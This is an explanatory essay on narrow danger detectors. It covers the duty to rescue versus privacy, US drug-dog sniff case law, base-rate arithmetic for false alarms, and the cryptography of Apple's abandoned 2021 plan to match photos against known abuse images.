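# Privacy-preserving detectors that reveal only narrow danger signals

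## What a narrow danger detector is, and the conflict it is meant to settle

A narrow danger detector is a monitoring system designed to reveal that a defined danger is present and as little else as possible. Examples include a dog trained to smell drugs in luggage, software that compares photographs with a list of known child abuse images, and a phone that calls an ambulance when its sensors register a car crash. The dog's handler learns nothing about the clothes in the suitcase, and the ambulance crew doesn't learn where the driver was going. People build such systems to find rare dangers among large amounts of private, harmless material, such as luggage, photo collections and messages.

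The conflict behind these detectors, between helping people in danger and respecting everyone's privacy, is older than the technology. People can help only if they notice the danger, and many dangers aren't visible from outside. A messaging service carries a threat to kill a partner in the same form as a shopping list. The company could find the threat only by examining everyone's messages, including those of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, are in no danger, and have a good claim to their privacy. So it must either intrude on nearly everyone to help a few people or leave those few in danger.

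### From a duty to rescue to a duty to look

Most philosophical writing on rescue goes back to an example in Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). If he walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, he ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes is insignificant compared with the child's death. Singer's general principle was that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. He thought a weaker principle was enough for his argument about famine relief, namely that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. T. M. Scanlon later defended a similar Rescue Principle, which holds that it is wrong for someone not to act when "presented with a situation" in which a slight or even moderate sacrifice would prevent something very bad.

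Both principles apply once someone knows that another person is in danger, and neither requires anyone to go looking for people in danger. Singer's passer-by has already seen the child, and Scanlon's rescuer already faces the situation. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, and that modern communication has widened what people can know and do about suffering far away. But he chose the refugees of East Bengal as his example partly because the news had covered them so thoroughly that nobody could plead ignorance.

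Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, tried to close that gap. They asked whether scientists who sequence a volunteer's genome for one purpose must also search it for other serious, treatable conditions. They compared two walkers. The first stands on a bridge, sees somebody in a fast river, and has a life preserver with a 50% chance of reaching them. The second hears a cry from a slow river where pranksters have raised false alarms before. There is a 50% chance that somebody is really drowning. The second walker could find out by walking a short way to the bridge, and a life preserver thrown from there would certainly save anyone in the water. Throwing the life preserver and walking to the bridge both require almost no sacrifice, and each has a 50% chance of saving a life. Koplin and colleagues saw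 no reason to require the throw but not the walk.

Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. A person who can prevent serious harm to someone else at small cost ought to do so.
2. Nobody can deliberately prevent a harm they haven't noticed.
3. Looking is sometimes cheap, and sometimes likely enough to find a person in danger that its expected benefit is large.
4. So people sometimes ought to look.

Such a duty could take over a person's life, so Koplin and colleagues limit it in two ways. The burden on the rescuer must be reasonable, however much good would follow, and the expected benefit must be large relative to that burden. Nobody has to search the oceans at random, but a fisherman who hears on the radio that a cruise ship has sunk nearby has to go and look, even if he can see no one from his boat. A low chance of success doesn't cancel the duty if the burden of looking is small enough. They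 cite an estimate that 1.7% of people, roughly one in 60, carry a variant on one list of 56 medically important genes, and argue that everyone ought to press a button that gave a one-in-60 chance of saving somebody. They conceded that genome searches were not yet that easy. Software that scans messages comes much closer, at least in the effort it requires of the searcher.

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller (2020) argues that the duty to rescue does not include a duty to look for people who need rescuing. The duty arises only when rescuer and victim encounter each other directly, and no one has to go where such encounters are likely. Someone who goes out of his way to avoid them is "something of a moral louse" but breaches no duty. Miller bases this partly on the rescuer's freedom. A duty that any distant need could trigger might make enormous demands on one person,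 whereas few people often find themselves next to someone who is drowning.

That reason has less force against organisations. Miller notes that where people are likely to need rescue, the duty should fall to paid professionals such as lifeguards, who spend most of the day watching. He also considers a drone operator who sees someone in danger through a remote camera, and accepts that the duty might widen if such cases became common. A large messaging company is in some ways more like the lifeguard than the passer-by, although its customers did not hire it to watch.

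### The cost to everyone else

Walking to the bridge takes a minute and burdens nobody else. That fits the formula Koplin and colleagues use, in which the burden on the rescuer is weighed against the benefit to the person in danger. Searching private messages also affects a third group, the great majority who are in no danger but whose messages the searcher still examines. This problem is mostly hidden in genomics, because the person whose data researchers search is also the person who could benefit. Koplin and colleagues add that if volunteers should be free to opt out of such findings, the duty to search depends on their consent.

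Watching someone can wrong them even when no injury follows. Miller gives the example of a stalker who never threatens or approaches his target, but whom she keeps seeing when she looks round. She can demand that he stop. A related objection in the debate on genomics is that searching beyond what a study needs deepens the breach of the volunteers' privacy. Koplin and colleagues answer that this objection belongs to a theory of researchers' special obligations to their volunteers, and that researchers also have the duties of any other moral agent. That may be right about where a duty to look could come from, but somebody still has to weigh the deeper breach of privacy.

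Mistaken warnings can also do harm. In *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, Nix (2026) replies to the same argument as applied to brain scans. He holds that a duty of easy rescue covers only interventions that are virtually certain to help the endangered person and to place little burden on either that person or the rescuer. The demand for near-certainty looks too strict, since it would excuse a walker who doesn't bother to throw a life preserver with an even chance of reaching its target. But he is right that the burdens matter. A healthy volunteer who is told of a possible brain lesion goes through needless tests and worry, and researchers can't know in advance which volunteers those will be.

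A defender of searching might argue that the people under observation also have a duty of rescue, because letting a machine scan their messages is a small burden and might save a child. Writers on medical ethics have had this argument about patient records. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, weighed the duty of easy rescue against confidentiality and the need for consent. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, replied that no version of the duty creates a perfect duty to take part, meaning one that leaves the individual no latitude, and that researchers must still ask for consent.

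### Choosing not to know

If the company chooses privacy, it doesn't look, and it may even make looking impossible by adopting end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Critics can then accuse it of wilful ignorance, or "choosing not to know what one can and should know", a phrase that *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?* (Bruno, 2024) takes from the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams. In one of Bruno's examples, from Watergate, the treasurer of President Nixon's re-election committee asked its finance chairman why Gordon Liddy, who was planning a burglary, wanted $83,000. The chairman replied that he did not want to know, and that the treasurer did not want to know either.

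Blame normally requires that a person could have known, with reasonable effort, what they ought to do. Bruno thinks that someone who arranges in advance not to know is still to blame, because they were reckless, even if they could no longer have known when they acted. His character Terry stops following a singer online because he suspects that her posts would show him that some of his habits are wrong. He misses a post about child labour and later buys the shoes it concerned. He can't know better in the shop, but when he unsubscribed he knew that he was risking some future wrong, much as a person who throws a lit firework into a subway entrance knows that somebody may be below. Tammy, by contrast, skips the television news to keep her head clear before an exam. She may miss the same fact, but she is blameless because it never occurred to her that the news might bear on her duties.

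A big messaging company can't claim Tammy's innocence, because it handles so many messages that it knows some involve danger, even if it can't say which. It doesn't quite match Terry either. He would have received his information without any effort and acted to stop it, while the company would have to extract information from people who never offered it. Bruno leaves open how much of a burden "reasonable effort" can include, and he allows that a person who avoids information reluctantly and for a respectable reason may have at least a partial excuse. So the charge is strong against a company that wants to avoid the obligations knowledge would bring, and much weaker against one that is protecting its users. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell which motive a company has.

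Some professionals settle the conflict by limiting their responsibility to what they happen to notice. In interviews for *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* (2017), many researchers denied any responsibility to look actively for signs of illness in research images. One biobank director said an alert researcher will notice such signs, but nobody can blame a researcher for not being alert.

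### The narrow detector as a way out

So far, people who search messages for threats have also learned about debts, illnesses and affairs. A narrow detector is an attempt to avoid this by having a machine examine everything and alert people only to danger. American courts have treated drug-sniffing dogs leniently on much the same reasoning, that a sniff reveals only contraband. If the detector works, people who pose no danger lose less privacy, perhaps much less, and the case for searching gets stronger.

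A narrow detector would also help surveillance meet a test that philosophers apply to more drastic intrusions. Fabre (2024) argues in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law* that states are sometimes morally obliged to seek out others' secrets, but only to prevent violations of fundamental rights, and only by means that are necessary, proportionate and effective. Reading everyone's messages is hard to call necessary if a less revealing method would find the same threats.

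How much a particular system reveals depends on its details, and five questions bring most of them out:

1. **What is the trigger?** The trigger is the condition that makes the detector raise an alarm. It may be a match with an item on a list. It may instead be a score from a classifier, a trained model that assigns new content to a category, such as nudity or a threat, with some rate of error. The system then raises an alarm whenever the score passes a cut-off.
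2. **What does the alarm disclose?** It could be a bare yes, a single image or a whole conversation.
3. **To whom?** The user, a parent, the company and the police are very different recipients.
4. **What happens next?** A warning on a screen and an officer at the door can follow from the same trigger.
5. **Who can change the trigger?** Whoever controls the list or the cut-off can make a narrow system wider.

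UK Biobank, a British health research project that scans volunteers' brains, hearts and bodies, is a useful test case, even though its scanners collect far more than a narrow detector would. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) describes its procedure. If a radiographer happens to notice something potentially serious and a radiologist confirms it, the project writes to the volunteer and their family doctor, and also sends the doctor the radiologist's report. Further medical assessment usually follows. UK Biobank itself drew up the list of findings that count as potentially serious, after consulting radiologists. Although volunteers received written information and gave consent, about a quarter of those who answered a questionnaire wrongly believed that they could choose whether to hear about such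 a finding.

### False alarms and base rates

A false positive is an alarm raised when there is no danger, and a false negative is a danger the detector misses. The number of each depends partly on the detector's quality and partly on the base rate, which is the share of monitored people or items that involve the danger. When the base rate is very low, most alarms are false even if the detector is excellent.

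Take 100 million messages, of which 100 involve real danger, a base rate of one in a million. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It finds 99 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of 99,999,900 harmless messages, which is about 100,000. Of roughly 100,100 alarms, 99 are real, or about one in a thousand. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real dangers that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, then

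$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about the base rate of one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the example.

One way to reduce wrong flags is to check every flagged message a second time. Suppose this check passes on 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. Another is to raise the cut-off so that the detector flags only the clearest cases. Suppose this cuts wrong flags to 0.001% of harmless messages but also lowers the share of real cases caught to 80%.

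| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Dangers missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 99 | about 100,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| With a second check | 94 | about 1,000 | 6 | 9% |
| With a higher cut-off | 80 | about 1,000 | 20 | 7% |

With these invented figures, the second check looks like the better option, but it has a drawback that isn't shown in the table. If the checkers are people, they must read about 100,000 private messages, nearly all of them harmless, to cut the alarms to a thousand. At a minute per message, that takes almost 1,700 hours. If the checker is another classifier, it helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

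Changing what the detector monitors can matter more than either remedy. Suppose the company runs the original detector only on 10,000 messages that recipients have reported, and 100 of them are dangerous. The detector again finds 99, with about 10 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms are real. However, it misses every dangerous message that nobody reported.

Real detectors involve the same trade-off. Gibson and colleagues ran two procedures on UK Biobank's first 1,000 imaged volunteers. When radiologists reviewed every scan, they raised alarms about 179 people, of whom 21 turned out to have a serious condition. The base rate was therefore about 2%, some 20,000 times higher than in the message example, yet most of the alarms were still false. The false alarms did harm, since 12 people without a serious diagnosis went through invasive procedures, compared with 11 people with one. Under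 the project's usual procedure, radiographers flagged 66 people and radiologists confirmed 18, of whom five had a serious condition. Compared with reviewing every scan, this spared 145 people a false alarm but missed 16 of the 21 people with a serious condition. UK Biobank judged the trade-off justified for a research project, partly because false alarms would also burden a publicly funded health service.

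## Drug-sniffing dogs: searches that reveal only contraband

Police dogs were narrow detectors long before any software was. American judges have argued for more than forty years about whether a dog's sniff is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable "searches and seizures". Officers normally need a warrant or at least some grounds for suspicion to carry out a search, and a judge can later decide whether they behaved reasonably. But the Amendment doesn't restrict a method that is neither a search nor a seizure, so the police may use it on anybody.

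### How the sniff stopped being a search

Drug agents became suspicious of Raymond Place at Miami airport, and when he landed in New York he refused to let agents search his two suitcases. They took the cases to another airport, where a dog reacted clearly to the smaller one and ambiguously to the larger. They kept both over the weekend, got a warrant for the smaller case and found 1,125 grams of cocaine in it. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for Place because the agents had held his luggage too long, but it also said that the dog sniff was not a search. The Court reasoned that the sniff didn't require opening the suitcase and revealed only whether narcotics were present, which spared the owner the embarrassment of having an officer go through his belongings. The justices knew of no other technique so limited and called it *sui generis*, one of a kind.

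In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a chemical test for cocaine was not a search, as it had held of a dog sniff the year before. Federal Express employees had opened a damaged parcel, found white powder inside four plastic bags and called in a federal agent, who tested a trace of it. The test shows only whether a substance is cocaine, so it can't distinguish sugar from talcum powder. The Court reasoned that a burglar in an empty summer cabin may have good reason to think nobody will find him, but the law doesn't have to respect that expectation. Congress had decided that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing cocaine privately, so a test that reveals whether a substance is cocaine, and no other private fact, compromises no legitimate privacy interest.

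The agents in both cases had strong grounds for suspicion before they used the dog or the test. Roy Caballes had merely been driving at 71 miles an hour in a 65 zone. A second trooper heard about the stop on the radio, drove over with his dog and walked it round the car while the first wrote out a warning ticket. The dog alerted at the trunk, the officers found marijuana, and Caballes received a 12-year sentence. The whole incident lasted less than ten minutes. The Supreme Court, in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), approved the sniff by six votes to two, on the assumption that the police knew nothing about him except that he had been speeding. Its argument had three premises:

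1. Police conduct is a search only if it compromises a legitimate interest in privacy.
2. Nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband, because nobody has a right to possess it.
3. A well-trained dog reveals only whether contraband is present.
4. So a sniff compromises no legitimate interest in privacy, and is not a search.

The claim that people have no legitimate privacy interest in contraband matters at least as much to this argument as the dog's narrowness. A dog that signalled only HIV medication in luggage would be just as narrow as a drug dog, but using it on airline passengers would be outrageous, because people have every right to keep an illness private. In *Jacobsen*, the Supreme Court confined its reasoning to contraband and warned in a footnote that possessing something privately isn't always illegitimate just because selling it is a crime. The argument therefore transfers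 badly to many other detectors of danger. Someone who is thinking of suicide, or whose partner is threatening them, possesses nothing forbidden and may badly want nobody to know.

### A perfect detector

Real dogs make mistakes, but some people would object even to a dog that made none. In his 1983 article *The Fourth Amendment as a Device for Protecting the Innocent*, which the Court cited in *Jacobsen*, Arnold Loewy imagines a utopia in which every police officer carries a divining rod that responds only to evidence of crime. The rod points the officer to a house, then to a room, then to a drawer, and then to the evidence. The police find everything and never search an innocent person. Loewy thought that the government has a right to look for evidence of crime and that nobody has a constitutional right to conceal it. In his view, the guilty get protection only because real police, who have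 no such rod, would otherwise search innocent people too.

Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Jacobsen*, warned that the Court's reasoning would let the police set up a cocaine scanner on a street corner and point it at every passer-by, or drive through a residential neighbourhood identifying each home with drugs inside. He agreed that the chemical test in this case was not a search, since powder packed in four bags inside a taped tube could hardly have been anything legal. But he objected to a general rule that depended on what the hidden thing turned out to be. Earlier courts had asked how a person had tried to keep something private, for example by locking it in a trunk, and had protected private telephone calls even when the callers were discussing crimes.

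Loewy's side can make the strong reply that an innocent passer-by loses nothing, because nobody stops her, touches her or learns anything about her that she could mind. Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Caballes* shows that a real dog falls far short of this standard. Dogs are intimidating, and having one circle the car on a public road embarrasses a driver whose only offence is speeding. Ginsburg also foresaw dogs sweeping car parks and inspecting cars at red lights. An invisible scanner would avoid the embarrassment but leave the police with the same unlimited power to scan.

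Simmons (2005), in *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes*, calls such methods binary searches because they reveal only whether illegal activity is present. He expected the ruling to lead to their widespread and indiscriminate use. He wanted trial judges to determine for themselves, perhaps beyond a reasonable doubt, that an alert indicates contraband before a technique qualified as a binary search.

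### A dog that makes mistakes

No ordinary drug dog would pass that test. "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction," Justice Souter wrote in his dissent in *Caballes*, citing figures from earlier cases. One dog was right 71% of the time, and another, working for the postal service, alerted wrongly four times out of 19. One court accepted a dog as reliable even though it gave false positives between 7% and 38% of the time. A study that Illinois had cited found false positives in 12.5% to 60% of artificial tests, depending on how long the dog had to search. Some dogs alerted to money, and one court said that as much as 80% of the cash in circulation carries drug residue.

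Souter was mainly concerned with what happens after an alert. When the agent in *Jacobsen* tested the powder, a negative result would have revealed nothing else and ended the matter. A dog's sniff of a closed container may also disclose only one fact, but if the dog alerts, the police open the container and see everything inside, including the owner's private papers. Some of the people searched have no drugs. The majority answered that the record contained no evidence on error rates, and that Caballes had not claimed that a mistaken alert reveals anything private by itself. Although a mistaken alert alone reveals nothing private, the majority ignored the search that police use the alert to justify.

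Later evidence supports Souter. Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants* describes a *Chicago Tribune* investigation of traffic stops in the Chicago suburbs from 2007 to 2009. Police found drugs or drug paraphernalia in only 44% of the vehicles to which dogs had alerted. Defenders of the dogs attributed some of the failures to traces of drugs no longer in the car, but conceded that this didn't explain them all. The article also attributes failures to poor training and to handlers who unconsciously signal to their dogs.

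The 44% figure depends on how many of the cars police chose contained drugs, as well as on the dogs' accuracy. If a dog wrongly alerts to one clean car in ten and only 2% of the cars it sniffs contain drugs, most of its alerts will be wrong. *Caballes* relies on alerts being accurate, but by allowing sniffs without any suspicion, it makes it easier for police to use dogs where few cars contain drugs and alerts are less reliable.

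The Court returned to reliability in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). A police dog named Aldo had alerted to Clayton Harris's truck twice, and neither search found any drug that Aldo was trained to detect, although the first turned up ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court wanted the police to produce the dog's field record, including its false alarms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement as too rigid. It held that if a genuine organisation has tested and certified a dog in a controlled setting, a court may presume that the dog's alert justifies a search, unless the defendant can show otherwise. Justice Kagan explained that field records understate a dog's misses, because officers rarely search a car when the dog stays quiet, and overstate its false alarms, because the dog may have correctly smelled drugs that were no longer there.

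Justice Kagan was right in *Florida v. Harris* that a controlled test measures a dog's nose better, since the testers know where the drugs are. But her point that dogs can respond to lingering smells weakens the argument in *Illinois v. Caballes* that a sniff reveals only contraband. If the drugs are gone, an alert to their residue may reveal only that a previous owner smoked them in the car. *Harris* also addressed a different question, whether an alert gives the police enough reason to search, and an alert can do that without being close to certain.

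*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Laurent Sacharoff Supporting Petitioner* (Sacharoff, 2026), which the law professor submitted to the Supreme Court, builds on that difference. Sacharoff argues that false alerts may be rare enough to justify a search afterwards and still common enough to give people a legitimate interest in avoiding the sniff. He thinks a false alert is harmful in itself, because it leads officers, and perhaps watching neighbours, to believe that an innocent person has drugs. Even an accurate alert can point to someone who has done nothing wrong, such as a host whose guest left marijuana in the bathroom, because possession is normally a crime only if the person knows about the drugs, and a dog cannot detect that knowledge.

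A change in the law can also widen what a dog's signal reveals. Kilo, a dog in Colorado, was trained to detect marijuana and several other drugs, and he gave the same signal for all of them. After the state legalised marijuana for adults, its supreme court held in *People v. McKnight* (2019) that Kilo's sniff was a search under the state constitution, because his signal could now indicate something legal.

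### At the front door

The Supreme Court had already considered a less selective instrument in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), where agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court held that police conduct a search when they use a device that is not in general public use to explore details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. In *Caballes*, it explained that a drug dog, unlike the imager, could not detect lawful activity, such as the hour at which "the lady of the house" takes her sauna.

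Sacharoff thinks this misreads *Kyllo*. The imager had detected no sauna, and the Court refused to sort the facts of a home into intimate and trivial ones. It treated every detail, even a rug on the hall floor, as intimate because it was inside the home. On that reading, a dog that detects cocaine through a front door has searched the house, however little else it reveals. Milstein (2003), in New York University's law review, doesn't dispute *Kyllo*'s outcome but thinks its reasoning is mistaken. Milstein argues that physical searches are suspect because of the collateral damage they can do, wherever they happen, and that a bright-line rule for the home doesn't account for this. On this view, a scan that exposed nothing innocent would deserve lenient treatment even in a bedroom.

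In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) the Court avoided choosing between these views. Police had taken a dog onto the porch of a Miami-area house after an unverified tip, and it alerted at the front door. Five justices held that this was a search because the officers had intruded on the owner's property. Visitors have an implied invitation to walk up to a door and knock, but not to bring a trained dog to look for evidence. Three of the five would also have relied on privacy, following *Kyllo*.

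The property argument helps much less in a block of flats, where the police may be entitled to stand in a shared corridor. Lower courts disagree about whether a sniff there is a search. Sacharoff contrasted a federal appeals court that said it was in 2016 with another that said it was not in 2010, and urged the Supreme Court to settle the matter. A method that picks up innocent facts can also be a search outside the home. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the police conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's location data from Google, through a procedure that began with every phone within 150 metres of the crime.

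### Does a scan that nobody reads invade privacy?

The legal dispute reflects a philosophical one about what privacy is and whether people lose any when a dog or computer examines their belongings but no human learns what it found.

On access accounts, people lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them. Kevin Macnish defends this view in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018) with the example of leaving his diary in a café and returning half an hour later to find that a stranger has it. He is relieved if she hasn't opened it, which suggests that he kept his privacy even though he temporarily lost control of the diary. The American judge Richard Posner argued similarly in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that when computers do the first sift of intelligence data, they invade nobody's privacy because a computer is not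 a conscious being. He added that this sifting protects privacy by keeping most of the material away from human readers. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs* jokingly applies the same idea to *Caballes*, saying that only the dog learns anything beyond whether drugs are present, and that it is too polite to tell its handler.

This is probably the best defence of narrow detectors. It explains why few people feel spied on by a spam filter that processes all their mail, and it means that scanning more people doesn't automatically harm privacy more. The defence isn't quite complete, because a dog's failure to alert is also informative. A handler who walks a dog past a thousand suitcases and gets two alerts has learned that the other 998 probably contain no drugs. In *Jacobsen* the majority dismissed a negative result as "nothing of special interest", which seems right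 for cocaine, but a negative result from the imaginary HIV dog would reveal a medical fact about the passenger.

Control accounts define privacy as a person's say over what others learn about them. In the classic version, from Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), people should determine for themselves when, how and to what extent information about them reaches others. A sniff takes that decision away even if the suitcase contains nothing illegal. In *Caballes*, Ginsburg gave the example of a bus passenger. An officer who wants to look inside the passenger's bag must ask, and the passenger can refuse, but a dog sniff gives the passenger no such chance. The same objection applies to Macnish's café story if the stranger runs his diary through a machine that beeps at confessions of crime, and it stays silent. Macnish would probably still be relieved, but he would have good reason to be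 annoyed with her.

An access theorist can accept the annoyance and say that she treated him with disrespect without reducing his privacy. Leonhard Menges, who defends the control account, comes close to this view in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?* (2020). He develops a version of the account on which people keep their privacy when others could easily get their information but never do. The two accounts therefore disagree less than their labels suggest about whether an unread scan reduces privacy, and more about whether it wrongs people in some other way.

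Philosophers in the republican tradition have an answer to that. Philip Pettit, its best-known contemporary defender, holds that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The historian Quentin Skinner applied this to surveillance in a 2013 interview, saying that someone's power to read his emails violates his liberty whether or not they use it. On this view, a perfectly accurate scanner can still be objectionable, depending on who could widen its use and who could stop them. Brennan's fear of the device on the street corner fits this account better than any theory about exposure.

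Someone who agrees with Posner might object that this argument would condemn every government, since all governments have powers they could abuse. Republican theorists reply that power is arbitrary only when the people subject to it have no effective way to check it. By that standard, drug dogs do quite well in one respect, because a handler can't make a dog find political leaflets by changing a setting. Ginsburg noted that trainers ordinarily prepare each dog for a single purpose, such as finding drugs, explosives or farm produce, although some dogs learn more than one. A digital counterpart such as Apple's planned photo matching relies on a list, which is much easier to change than a dog's training. Dogs do badly in another respect, because *Caballes* removed the check on their use by holding that a sniff is not a search, so no judge has to ask why the police chose a particular car.

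In *Place*, Justice Blackmun had suggested a way to keep that check, and Brennan quoted it in *Jacobsen*. A court could call the sniff a search, but one minor enough for the police to carry out on reasonable suspicion, without a warrant. The fact that a sniff reveals so little would then count in favour of the police without deciding the case, and the court could also consider what the dog was looking for. Both dissenters in *Caballes* distinguished explosives from drugs. Ginsburg pointed out that the Court had allowed roadblocks to catch drunk drivers, who are an immediate threat to life, but had forbidden roadblocks to catch drug carriers, which served only a general interest in fighting crime. She thought that sniffing for bombs would probably be lawful without any suspicion, even if it counted as a search, because of the immediate danger.

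## Apple's plan to match photos against known abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to compare each photo on its way to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, with a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Apple would learn about an account only if it held a collection of listed images. The system was much like a drug dog, because merely possessing CSAM is a crime, as it is with illegal drugs, and that was what mattered most in *Caballes*. Apple also used cryptography to limit what its own staff could find out. Protests led Apple to postpone the plan within weeks, and it abandoned it in December 2022.

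### Recognising copies

Apple's list would have contained hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from files, rather than the pictures themselves. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone could evade a list of such hashes by resizing the images. A perceptual hash stays the same or similar when someone resizes, recompresses or slightly crops an image.

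Companies also use hashes because in many countries they cannot legally keep abuse images for comparison. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, is allowed to hold such images and supplies companies with the hashes. The Internet Watch Foundation does similar work in Britain.

The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. It gives each image a 1,152-bit code, and two images count as a match if their codes are close enough. More than 150 organisations use it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies normally scan for CSAM. A company's servers hash everything that users upload and compare the hashes with those of known abuse images. Staff may check suspected matches, and in the United States the company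 must report the CSAM it finds to NCMEC.

Hash matching can find only images that somebody has already found and listed. *CaseLinker* (2026) points out that it also does not identify who made an image or who the victim is. *Outside Looking In* (2022) cites research in which 84% of reported abuse images had turned up only once, and a list of known images does not catch those. A classifier can flag new images, but it has to judge what a picture shows, which is harder than recognising a copy. Matching therefore mostly identifies people who collect or share old material. Some of them also abuse children, but a match is much weaker evidence that a particular child is in danger now than a cry from the river is that somebody is drowning. Finding old material still matters to the victims, whose pictures may circulate for decades.

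Scanning on a server works only if the company can read its customers' photos, so end-to-end encryption rules it out. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's device, for example before it is encrypted and sent. Intelligence and police agencies had lobbied for it since 2018, and Apple was the first company to propose a concrete design.

### From the list to the report

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review, Apple (2021), set out the process:

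1. **The list.** Child-safety organisations compute hashes from their own collections with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, which produces a 96-bit code. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations under different governments have supplied.
2. **Blinding.** Apple encrypts the list so that nobody can read it on a phone, and puts the same copy into the operating system for every user in the world.
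3. **Matching.** Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone hashes it and attaches a "safety voucher". This holds the photo's NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy, under two layers of encryption.
4. **Unlocking.** Apple can open the outer layer only if the photo matches the list, and the inner layer only if the account has more than a set number of matches, initially 30.
5. **Checking.** Apple's servers test the low-resolution copies with a second, independent perceptual hash. If that agrees, Apple's reviewers look at them.
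6. **Reporting.** If the reviewers see CSAM, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user can appeal to get the account back.

The outer layer relies on private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. In Apple's version, as the computer science blog Decentralized Thoughts explains, only Apple learns the result. This version uses points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily add such points or multiply one by a whole number, but nobody has published a practical way to work out that number from the original and resulting points.

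Apple chooses a secret number $\alpha$. It converts each listed hash $x$ into a point $H(x)$ and puts $\alpha H(x)$ in the table that goes to every phone, together with a public point $g$ and its multiple $\alpha g$. When a phone processes a photo with hash $y$, it reads the entry $P$ from the place in the table where $y$ would be. It then picks two random numbers, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and computes

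$$Q = \beta H(y) + \gamma g, \qquad S = \beta P + \gamma(\alpha g)$$

The phone locks the voucher with a key made from $S$, then sends Apple the voucher and $Q$, but not $S$. Apple multiplies $Q$ by its secret number $\alpha$ and gets $\beta\alpha H(y) + \gamma\alpha g$. If the photo is on the list, $P$ equals $\alpha H(y)$, so Apple's result equals $S$ and the outer layer opens. If the photo isn't on the list, $S$ is a random point that Apple can't calculate. The phone's owner can't tell which has happened, because without $\alpha$ a real entry in the table looks like random data.

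The inner layer uses threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are useless until somebody has enough of them. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two pieces should reveal it. The pieces can be points on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on the line $y = 7 + 3x$. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Any two points determine the line and therefore reveal the 7. To require 30 pieces, the line is replaced with a curve that takes 30 points to determine. In Apple's design, the secret is the key to the inner layer of all the vouchers from one user's device, and each matching photo gives Apple one more point.

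Apple could still have counted the vouchers whose outer layer opened and learned that somebody had, say, five matches. To prevent that, phones would sometimes upload synthetic vouchers. Their outer layer always opens, but they contain random numbers instead of a point on the curve. In Decentralized Thoughts' example, Apple sees 95 apparent matches on an account, of which 25 are real and 70 synthetic. It can't tell the two kinds apart or work out how many are real. Once there are enough real points, an algorithm can pick out those that lie on one curve, and Apple can unlock only the matching photos.

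The cryptographer Benny Pinkas reviewed the system for Apple and confirmed its security proofs. His *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (2021) also points out that if a user has fewer matches than the threshold, everything in the vouchers stays encrypted "even if some of these photos contain CSAM content", a consequence Apple's publicity hardly mentioned. A man with 25 genuine abuse images would look the same to Apple as a man with none. In Bruno's terms, Apple was arranging in advance not to know, although for a respectable reason, since the same rule protected everyone with a few false matches. The rule limited only what the matching process revealed, and Apple already had a copy of the photos on its servers.

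### Thirty matches and one in a trillion

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and found three false matches with NCMEC's list. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. For its calculations, Apple assumed a much higher error rate of one photo in a million, and it wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. If each of a billion accounts had a one-in-a-trillion risk each year, one would be wrongly flagged every thousand years on average.

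To see how a threshold achieves this, take a library of a million photos. At an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of false matches, $\lambda$, is 1. If each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least $k$ false matches is very nearly

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{j}}{j!}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the chance of 14 or more false matches is about 4.5 in a trillion, slightly above Apple's target. The chance of 15 or more is about 0.3 in a trillion, so a threshold of 15 already meets the target for this library. The table shows how much the required threshold depends on the error rate.

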